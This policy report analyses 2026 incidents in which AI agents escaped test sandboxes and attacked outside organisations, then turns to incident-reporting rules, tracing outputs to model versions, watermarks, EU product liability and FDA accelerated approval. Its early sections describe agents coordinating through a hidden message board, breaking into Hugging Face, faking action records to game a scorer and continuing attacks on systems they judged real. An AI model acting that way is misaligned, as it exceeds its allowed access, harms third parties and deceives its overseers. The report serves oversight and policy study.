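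| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | September | – |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (victim), 21 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Trajectory Labs: Epoch AI's website | 20 October | – | 16 November | Epoch AI |

In the visa and police cases, the models submitted false or incomplete information through forms on public websites, without breaking into anything. The State Department processed none of the visa applications, and a spam filter stopped the police tip, which was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The Australian case was more serious. OpenAI apologised for it in September, and Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes it as the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website.

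Some of the dates are uncertain. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) places 19 of the visa forms in August 2025, which would mean they went unnoticed for more than a year. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives only the months.

The list is also incomplete. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported more unauthorised actions during security evaluations in early August. In September, Anthropic revealed a fourth case of a model entering outside systems (Muncaster, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company told investigators about more than 80 losses of control but made only 27 public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes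 that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated computers that should have kept the agents from reaching the internet or each other.

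The first sign of trouble came two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in a shared store of software packages asking other agents for a missing file, according to OpenAI's technical report. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. In late May an internal team noticed the board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

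On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. The next day, investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the store. They took it offline and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not understand the significance of the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

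By 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access again. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

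The agents' written reasoning shows that they were trying to cheat on the test. Many had impossible tasks and had already worked out the secret answer by a forbidden method. They expected the automatic scorer to reject an answer obtained that way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve their scores.

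Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had told law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found agents that had broken into its research systems. On 20 July they connected these agents to the Hugging Face attack, and they disclosed the connection on 21 July.

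OpenAI (2026) corrected its first account within a week. The first account had called the more capable of the two models "pre-release", which suggested an upcoming product, but the model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The company also disclosed that agents had used four accounts on four other services.

### The shutdown and the training pauses

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the prototype and its derivatives by 25 July. It found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

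These measures stopped the agents but could not undo the intrusion. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace stolen credentials, and both companies spent weeks determining what the agents had taken.

OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever the models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it had improved those monitors using what it learned from the breach, so the estimate probably overstates how well they would have worked in July.

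More alerts alone might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. According to California's complaint, there was a similar delay on 20 September, when an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened.

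### What outside investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. This gives their account of the board a solid basis.

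The investigators could say much less about the causes. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how good OpenAI's safeguards and response were. The investigators could not run the prototype themselves. OpenAI could redact any information that was not public, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype.

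Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but almost none of the investigators' data predated 7 July. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI for information about what happened in May and June, when the company had its best chances to prevent the attack.

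Many transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that it misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions. The known fakes were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones.

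METR had called for investigators to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepted that this could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on a repost of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

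OpenAI has since announced a pilot programme that gives METR and three other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material.

### What Anthropic found when it searched its records

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found all three breaches by the next day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Evidence of the earliest breach had been available since April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

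In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it access. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It obtained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued even after its reasoning identified the system as real.
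- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was online. The model considered that this might be a real attack, then reasoned that it was still in a simulation.
- An internal test model broke into a company's web application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison between models. The breaches nevertheless led to a temporary halt in training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

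The three breaches came from six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If its staff had checked 1,000 runs at random, they would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. A developer therefore needs to search the whole record to find incidents this rare.

Anthropic later extended its search to tests in which models were deliberately given internet access. It found nothing as severe as the earlier breaches, but did find most of the milder cases it disclosed in October. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false homicide tip and another nine to tell Philadelphia police. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

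### Why monitoring from the day of release would miss these events

Most of the events happened during training or testing. Monitoring that began at release would have missed them, even though they affected real organisations. Developers also faced little outside scrutiny, because an unreleased model has no customers who could complain.

A requirement to prove safety before release would not have been enough either. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, so it would not have needed approval. The tests that caused the breaches are also the kind developers would use to show that a model is safe before release, so a regulator who demanded more of them without requiring secure test environments could increase the risk to outsiders.

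These events are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave the same way. Developers switch off some safeguards in cybersecurity tests to measure the most a model can do. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked its three breaches. Both are the companies' own claims. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, was already publicly available in a more restricted form.

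Developers therefore need to start monitoring when they first give a model tools in training. They can use the same methods after release, but an outside body that counts harms also needs access to the monitoring records from training.

### What near misses reveal

In October, three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published guidance that distinguishes near misses from "control incidents". Hoefer explains that an agent causes a control incident when it takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside is affected. A near miss creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The Hugging Face attack was a control incident by this definition and did real harm, but people worried about catastrophe would still see it as a near miss, because the harm fell short of one.

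A single well-documented event can show how a failure develops. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This suggests that agents often looked for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks or stop safely, and it can test whether this works without waiting for another attack.

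A later experiment suggests the same mechanism. Trajectory Labs, a research company, gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs a mathematics test, for answers that didn't exist. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that Epoch could not confirm this. If the identification is correct, the problem extends beyond OpenAI's models.

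Counting near misses is much less informative about catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes in a year is roughly the number of near misses multiplied by the chance that such an event becomes catastrophic. Investigators can count the near misses but have no good way of estimating that chance. If there have been 80 comparable events and no catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/80, or nearly 4 per cent per event. At that rate, another 80 events would cause three catastrophes on average. But the true chance could be one in a million, in which case the next 80 would almost certainly cause none.

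The events are not really comparable or independent, so even that bound is doubtful. The 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack could count as one event or 700. The total also depends on definitions and on how hard people search. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, far more than California's 80.

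Even a reliable fall in near misses might not mean much less danger. Suppose a developer has 100 near misses a year. Ninety come from impossible tasks, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming catastrophic. The other ten come from a different fault, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Fixing the impossible tasks would cut near misses by 90 per cent but expected catastrophes by less than 1 per cent. Investigators therefore need to study the causes of near misses separately.

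### Which incidents developers must report

No US federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that they discover in testing. As CNA explained in September, other laws may apply if the behaviour exposes personal data or causes a cybersecurity incident that matters to a public company's investors. The main rules aimed at AI differ in what they cover:

| Rule | Events | Position in 2026 |
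|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | OpenAI notified the EU about Hugging Face |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving injury, death or catastrophic risk | Officials said Hugging Face fell below the threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
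| White House task force's demand | Any incident involving a company's models, immediately | In force as a demand, with no stated penalties |

The task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded notification after Anthropic's October disclosures and said it was "not optional". It then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. The guidance from the three agencies is voluntary.

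California's decision follows from how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. One category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Two other categories, loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its weights, count only if they cause death or injury. The Hugging Face attack caused none of these harms.

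It is harder to say whether the law's remaining category applies. That category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, except in evaluations designed to elicit such deception. The agents faked some records of their actions, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, not OpenAI's staff. Officials could reasonably conclude that this fell outside the definition, although the same methods might also deceive a human investigator. California's later lawsuit relies instead on public nuisance and unfair competition laws.

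The European rules have gaps too. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised draft reporting guidelines for high-risk AI systems for assuming that each incident would be one event caused by one system. The drafts also gave outside researchers and users no clear way to report incidents. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents over several days, and an outside organisation noticed it first.

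### GovAI's proposals and the objections to wider reporting

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, proposes seven changes:

- Require developers to report near misses.
- Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Require more reliable ways to connect agents with those responsible for them.
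- Specify which data developers must keep.
- Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
- Make developers plan and carry out fixes, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have covered the warning signs that OpenAI saw before July. A report in late May might have prompted an outside expert to ask why isolated agents were exchanging notes. But OpenAI's staff would first have had to recognise the notes as reportable, so a regulator would need to give concrete examples as well as a general definition.

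Companies may resist reporting candidly because their reports can be used against them. Hoefer points out that a record of what engineers knew, and when, would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. OpenAI has complained that California's lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that affects the whole industry. A safe harbour could reduce this fear, but one that was too broad could protect a company that had ignored repeated warnings. A narrower one could protect the act of reporting while leaving the company liable for harm to others.

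If developers reported every blocked connection or failed attempt to cheat, regulators could overlook the serious cases among tens of thousands of minor ones. A short standard form would probably be enough for most near misses, and developers would report promptly only when an agent reaches an outside system or gains control of the developer's own. Independent investigations would have to be rarer still because they take so much time. Three experts spent six days on the Hugging Face attack and never examined how training had produced the behaviour.

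## Tracing a harmful output to the model and version that produced it

Investigators could trace the Hugging Face attack to particular agents because OpenAI had kept the agents' transcripts. A person who is harmed after following a chatbot's advice may have only a screenshot. To hold a developer responsible, someone has to establish which model and version produced the output, whether a fault in that version explains it, and whether the output caused the harm. Settling one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A log may prove which version gave bad advice even if that version was working normally, and an investigator may find a fault but then learn that the user ignored the advice.

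### Following one answer back

Suppose a pharmacy's app wrongly tells a customer that two painkillers are safe to combine. The pharmacy built the app on another company's model, so the mistake could have arisen at any of six points.

| Step | What may have gone wrong | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The app cut off part of her question or added an outdated leaflet | The full text sent and received |
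| System prompt | An instruction to be brief removed a warning | A dated copy of the instructions |
| Router | Software sent the request to a weaker model or the wrong server | The model and group of servers chosen |
| Model version | The weights themselves produce bad advice | An exact version identifier |
| Safety filter | The filter was off or missed the danger | The filter's version, score and decision |
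| Serving hardware and software | A bug distorted the choice of words | The type of chip, software build and sampling settings |

The pharmacy holds some of these records and the developer holds the rest. A request identifier, a code attached to each request, lets them match the two sets. Without it, they have to compare times and wording, which is unreliable when thousands of customers ask similar questions.

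A record of the weights alone can miss the cause of a harmful output, such as a change to the system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

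Businesses can reduce uncertainty about which version produced an output by using a pinned version, which the provider promises not to change. Outsiders have trouble checking whether providers keep this promise. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, so the researchers don't know how many of their detections were false alarms.

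Even with all six records, an investigator who reruns the customer's question may get a different answer. Models usually choose words partly at random, and the probabilities shift slightly depending on what other requests the server is handling. The investigator therefore has to rerun the question many times. Suppose the dangerous advice appears in 40 of 1,000 runs on the faulty set-up and 10 of 1,000 on a working one. If the fault only adds bad answers, it accounts for about 30 of the 40, so there is a 75 per cent chance that it caused the customer's bad answer. If the advice instead appears in 30 of the working set-up's runs, the chance is only 25 per cent.

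### How three faults degraded Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows that tracing an output to its source can be hard even for a developer with access to every server. Between August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix released from 4 September, finished on 18 September |
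| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, Opus 3 on 12 September |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. The routing error affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with the change.

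By then Anthropic had opened an investigation, after weeks of complaints. The reports were confusing because the faults caused different symptoms on different platforms. The router also tended to keep sending a user to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users during the period had at least one misrouted message.

The compiler bug was the hardest to diagnose. Parts of the system calculated probabilities at different levels of precision, so they could identify different words as the most likely. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August it fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether engineers had turned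 on debugging tools. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic's public list of affected models changed as the investigation continued. On 9 September Willison (2025) quoted a notice from Anthropic that listed Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 as affected by one of the bugs. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 on 12 September. An Opus 3 customer who checked the notice between those dates would have wrongly concluded that the bug did not explain her bad answers.

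Anthropic gives two main reasons for the delay. Its evaluations gave noisy results and missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the answers people were complaining about. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

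The routing error lasted 30 days before Anthropic began to release a fix. Even a customer who had correctly recorded "Sonnet 4" with every answer would not have known which answers came from the wrong servers.

### Comparing outputs from outside

Customers can't inspect a provider's servers, but they can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from both sources. For any two answers to the same prompt, the similarity k is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The test statistic is:

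D = (average k within the trusted answers) + (average k within the suspect answers) − 2 × (average k between the two groups)

If both groups come from the same model, answers should be about as similar between groups as within them, so D should be close to zero. Suppose the trusted copy answers "take one tablet daily" and "take one tablet nightly", while the suspect service answers "take two capsules daily" and "take two capsules nightly". Counting each word as a token, the two answers within each group match in three positions. The four pairs between groups match in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5, so D is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 3.

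To find out whether 3 is unusually high, the tester regroups the answers at random and recalculates D. Four answers can be divided into two pairs in three ways, which give D values of 3, 0 and −3. The true grouping has the highest value, but that would happen by chance one time in three, so two answers from each source are not enough. With four from each, there are 35 groupings, and the lowest possible p-value (the probability of a D at least this high if the models are the same) falls to 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent.

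Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each. With false alarms limited to 5 per cent, its median detection rate was 77.4 per cent for models that had a watermark or ran at reduced numerical precision. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the providers, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that the company learned of the results only on publication.

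A difference in outputs doesn't show that the answers are more dangerous. A service can also pass the test without faithfully providing the model it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, cautions that the test covers only the prompts sampled.

Bad answers are especially difficult to detect when they make up a small proportion of the total. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, simulates providers that secretly send 10 per cent of requests to a cheaper model. The researchers raised the threshold for an alarm because honest providers also differ in their settings. With that threshold, adapted versions of Gao and colleagues' test and the later test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) detected none of the main substitutions in the comparison. The company's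 own method detected between 33 and 100 per cent of them with 200 requests, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on any honest service. However, it missed one older model completely under ordinary settings. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests, so a sample of 200 would have included fewer than two bad answers on average.

*KBF* (2026) reports a better result using questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The method detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With only 16 such comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17 per cent, which would be too high to accuse a company of fraud on this evidence alone.

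Cheaper tests can run continuously. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" and record the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. In trials with small deliberate changes, the test gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the older method. But only 23 per cent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, supplied these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using prompts for which two or more next tokens tie as the most likely, so even a slight change to the model can alter the visible answer.

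None of these tests can identify which version wrote a single answer six months ago. They compare samples of answers, so someone must have been collecting them at the time. A business that depends on a model could store the model's replies to a few fixed prompts every day, which would at least show whether the service changed around the date of a complaint.

### Open-weight and fine-tuned models

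If the pharmacy runs its own copy of an open-weight model, the original developer has no logs of the customer's conversation. The pharmacy may also have fine-tuned the model, so its answers no longer match those of the published version. Investigators then need a fingerprint, a feature that survives fine-tuning and links the copy to its source.

Some methods identify a model by a fingerprint taken from its weights. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that its own method still gave nearly perfect matches after fine-tuning, while some older methods weakened. Pruning, which removes parts of a model, almost entirely erased one of the older fingerprints. These methods require access to the suspect model's weights, which a company may refuse to hand over without a court order.

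Other methods need only the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether a suspect model resembles its supposed parent more than it resembles unrelated models. But similarity can mislead, because separately trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its real derivative, as Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*.

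Kuditipudi and colleagues instead use the order of the training data. Models tend to memorize examples from late in training better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled its data at random, an unrelated model should favor the later examples only by chance, so the developer can calculate an exact p-value. Only someone with a record of the training order can run the test, and many developers are reluctant to disclose their data. The test also identifies the base model, not the fine-tuned version. To find out who introduced a fault, investigators would still have to test the original model with the same prompt.

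A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's writing. In a common scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine which words are "green" at each step, and the software makes green words slightly more likely. If half the vocabulary is green, an unwatermarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 130 would be more than four standard deviations above that, which would be strong evidence of the watermark.

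Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the watermarking step that favours green words. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) therefore builds the preference into the weights. The developer must keep the original weights secret, so this method cannot protect a model whose weights are already public. Fine-tuning can also erode a watermark, as *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) and *OpenMarkX* (2025) found with their own designs. The table shows which methods remain useful, with watermark figures given at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

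| Method | Unmodified open-weight model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer's request logs | None exist; only the operator can keep logs | The same |
| Comparison of outputs | Works if the tester can query the service | Can show that the model has changed, but not its origin |
| Training order, with queries to the model | Works, given enough queries | p-value of about 1 in 100 million or lower for all but six of more than 40 derivatives |
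| Training order, from text alone | A few hundred tokens if the developer retrains part of the model; otherwise several hundred thousand | In small-scale trials, failed after fine-tuning on as many documents as 1% of the original training |
| Watermark added during generation | The operator can switch it off | The same |
| Watermark in the weights | At least 99% detected (*OpenStamp*); 92% (*OpenMarkX*) | 60% and 66% on two models after 1,000 steps (*WoE Wrote It?*); 17% after 1,500 steps (*OpenMarkX*) |

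A watermark detector with a 1 per cent false positive rate can still be too unreliable for a court because, as in searches for users in crisis, true matches are rare and false alarms can outnumber them. If 100 of 100,000 suspicious posts came from a watermarked model, a detector that found 99 of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would be correct for only about 9 per cent of the posts it flagged. A watermark is much stronger evidence when investigators already have another reason to suspect that model.

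### What a claimant has to prove in court

In the Raine lawsuit, both the parents and OpenAI rely on chat logs. The complaint names GPT-4o, so evidence about how a newer model answers would not establish how GPT-4o behaved.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes such evidence easier to obtain. It treats software as a product and applies to products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026. Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted* gives the date as first published, "after December 9, 2026". The old rules cover only products from before 9 December, so a correction in May 2026 changed the date to include products launched that day. For AI services that companies update continually, courts may have to decide when a new version counts as a new product.

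The customer in the painkiller example could sue without first working out whether the app or the model was at fault. A product's maker is liable for defective components it built in, the component's maker is liable too, and she can claim the full amount from either. A business that substantially modifies someone else's product and markets the result counts as its manufacturer, which could include a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

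The claimant would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical material in an understandable form.

The court also has to presume some facts, though the company can try to disprove them:

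- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from the defect.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely.

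Thai characters in English dosage instructions would be an obvious malfunction, but fluent, wrong advice is harder to classify because a model can give it even when everything is working as intended. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the cause was software or an update under its control. A developer therefore probably could not avoid liability for a fault like Anthropic's routing error by showing that the model was sound at launch.

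The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover someone who only loses money by following bad investment advice.

### How long to keep the records

A claimant has three years to sue after she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims generally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. But the disclosure duty covers only evidence the company still has, and the directive sets no period for keeping logs. A developer that deletes conversations after 30 days may have nothing to disclose by the time a user recognises the harm.

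Keeping every conversation for ten years would be a poor solution. People tell chatbots about illnesses, relationships and suicidal thoughts, and thieves or litigants could obtain the stored text. Users who know this may stop asking for help.

The technical records are much less sensitive than the conversations, so a developer could delete a conversation but keep its request identifier, time, version, routing and filter decision for years. At 200 bytes per conversation, the hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 7.3 terabytes of these records a year, which is cheap to store. The developer would also have to keep the old weights and software so that investigators could rerun the version that produced the output.

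The developer could also store a hash of each conversation, a short code computed from the text that would change if anyone altered a word. If a customer later produced her saved conversation, the developer could recompute the hash to confirm that the text was genuine and identify which version had produced it. This wouldn't help a user who had lost her copy, and the developer couldn't search the hashes for similar cases.

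To find harms that develop slowly, such as growing delusions, a developer needs the text of conversations over months. Automated tools could search recent conversations without staff reading most of them, and the developer could keep text for longer when a user reports a problem or agrees to it. It is harder to decide how long to keep conversations automatically flagged for self-harm, because they may be essential evidence after a death but are among those users would most want deleted.

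## Accelerated drug approval as a precedent

Good records let a developer investigate a harm after somebody reports it, but they don't oblige the developer to look for harms, or to stop offering the model if it fails to look. Some drug companies do have such a duty. Under accelerated approval, introduced in 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies sell certain drugs before proving that patients benefit, on condition that they prove it afterwards. The program has more than 30 years of results, so it is a useful test of whether regulators can accept post-deployment evidence in place of some premarket assurance.

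### How the US pathway works

The FDA created the pathway during the HIV/AIDS crisis, when its usual trial requirements were delaying treatments for people with a fatal disease. A drug goes through five steps:

1. The company shows that the drug treats a serious or life-threatening condition and offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments.
2. It runs a trial that measures a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. For a cancer drug, the trial might measure whether tumours shrink, because finding out whether patients live longer would take years.
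3. The FDA approves the drug if it considers the surrogate reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and doctors can start prescribing it.
4. The company runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients feel better, function better or live longer.
5. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a full one. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval, or the company can withdraw the drug itself.

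*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a report from a US institute that assesses the value of medicines, explains that a good surrogate must predict how the outcome will change after treatment. Fever accompanies many infections but can be a poor surrogate, because a drug may lower a patient's temperature without treating the infection. Accelerated approval is for surrogates that lack the evidence the FDA requires to accept them for full approval, as it does LDL cholesterol for heart disease.

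Accelerated approval has brought some very effective drugs to patients early, including HIV treatments and the leukaemia drug Gleevec. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

The European Union has a similar scheme, conditional marketing authorisation. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* lists its four criteria: the benefits outweigh the risks on the available data, the company can probably supply full data later, patients have an unmet need, and the value of having the drug now outweighs the risk of the missing data. An authorisation lasts one year, and regulators renew it annually until the data are complete, as *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* explains. The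 EU had granted 89 of these authorisations by the end of 2023, according to *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*.

### How the approvals turned out

Studies of the US pathway differ in what they count and which drugs they cover. Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* counts indications, the specific uses for which the FDA approves a drug. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counts drug applications. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, by Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, covers only cancer drugs. *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, by Dardouri and DiStefano, counts overdue study requirements.

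| Study | Population and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
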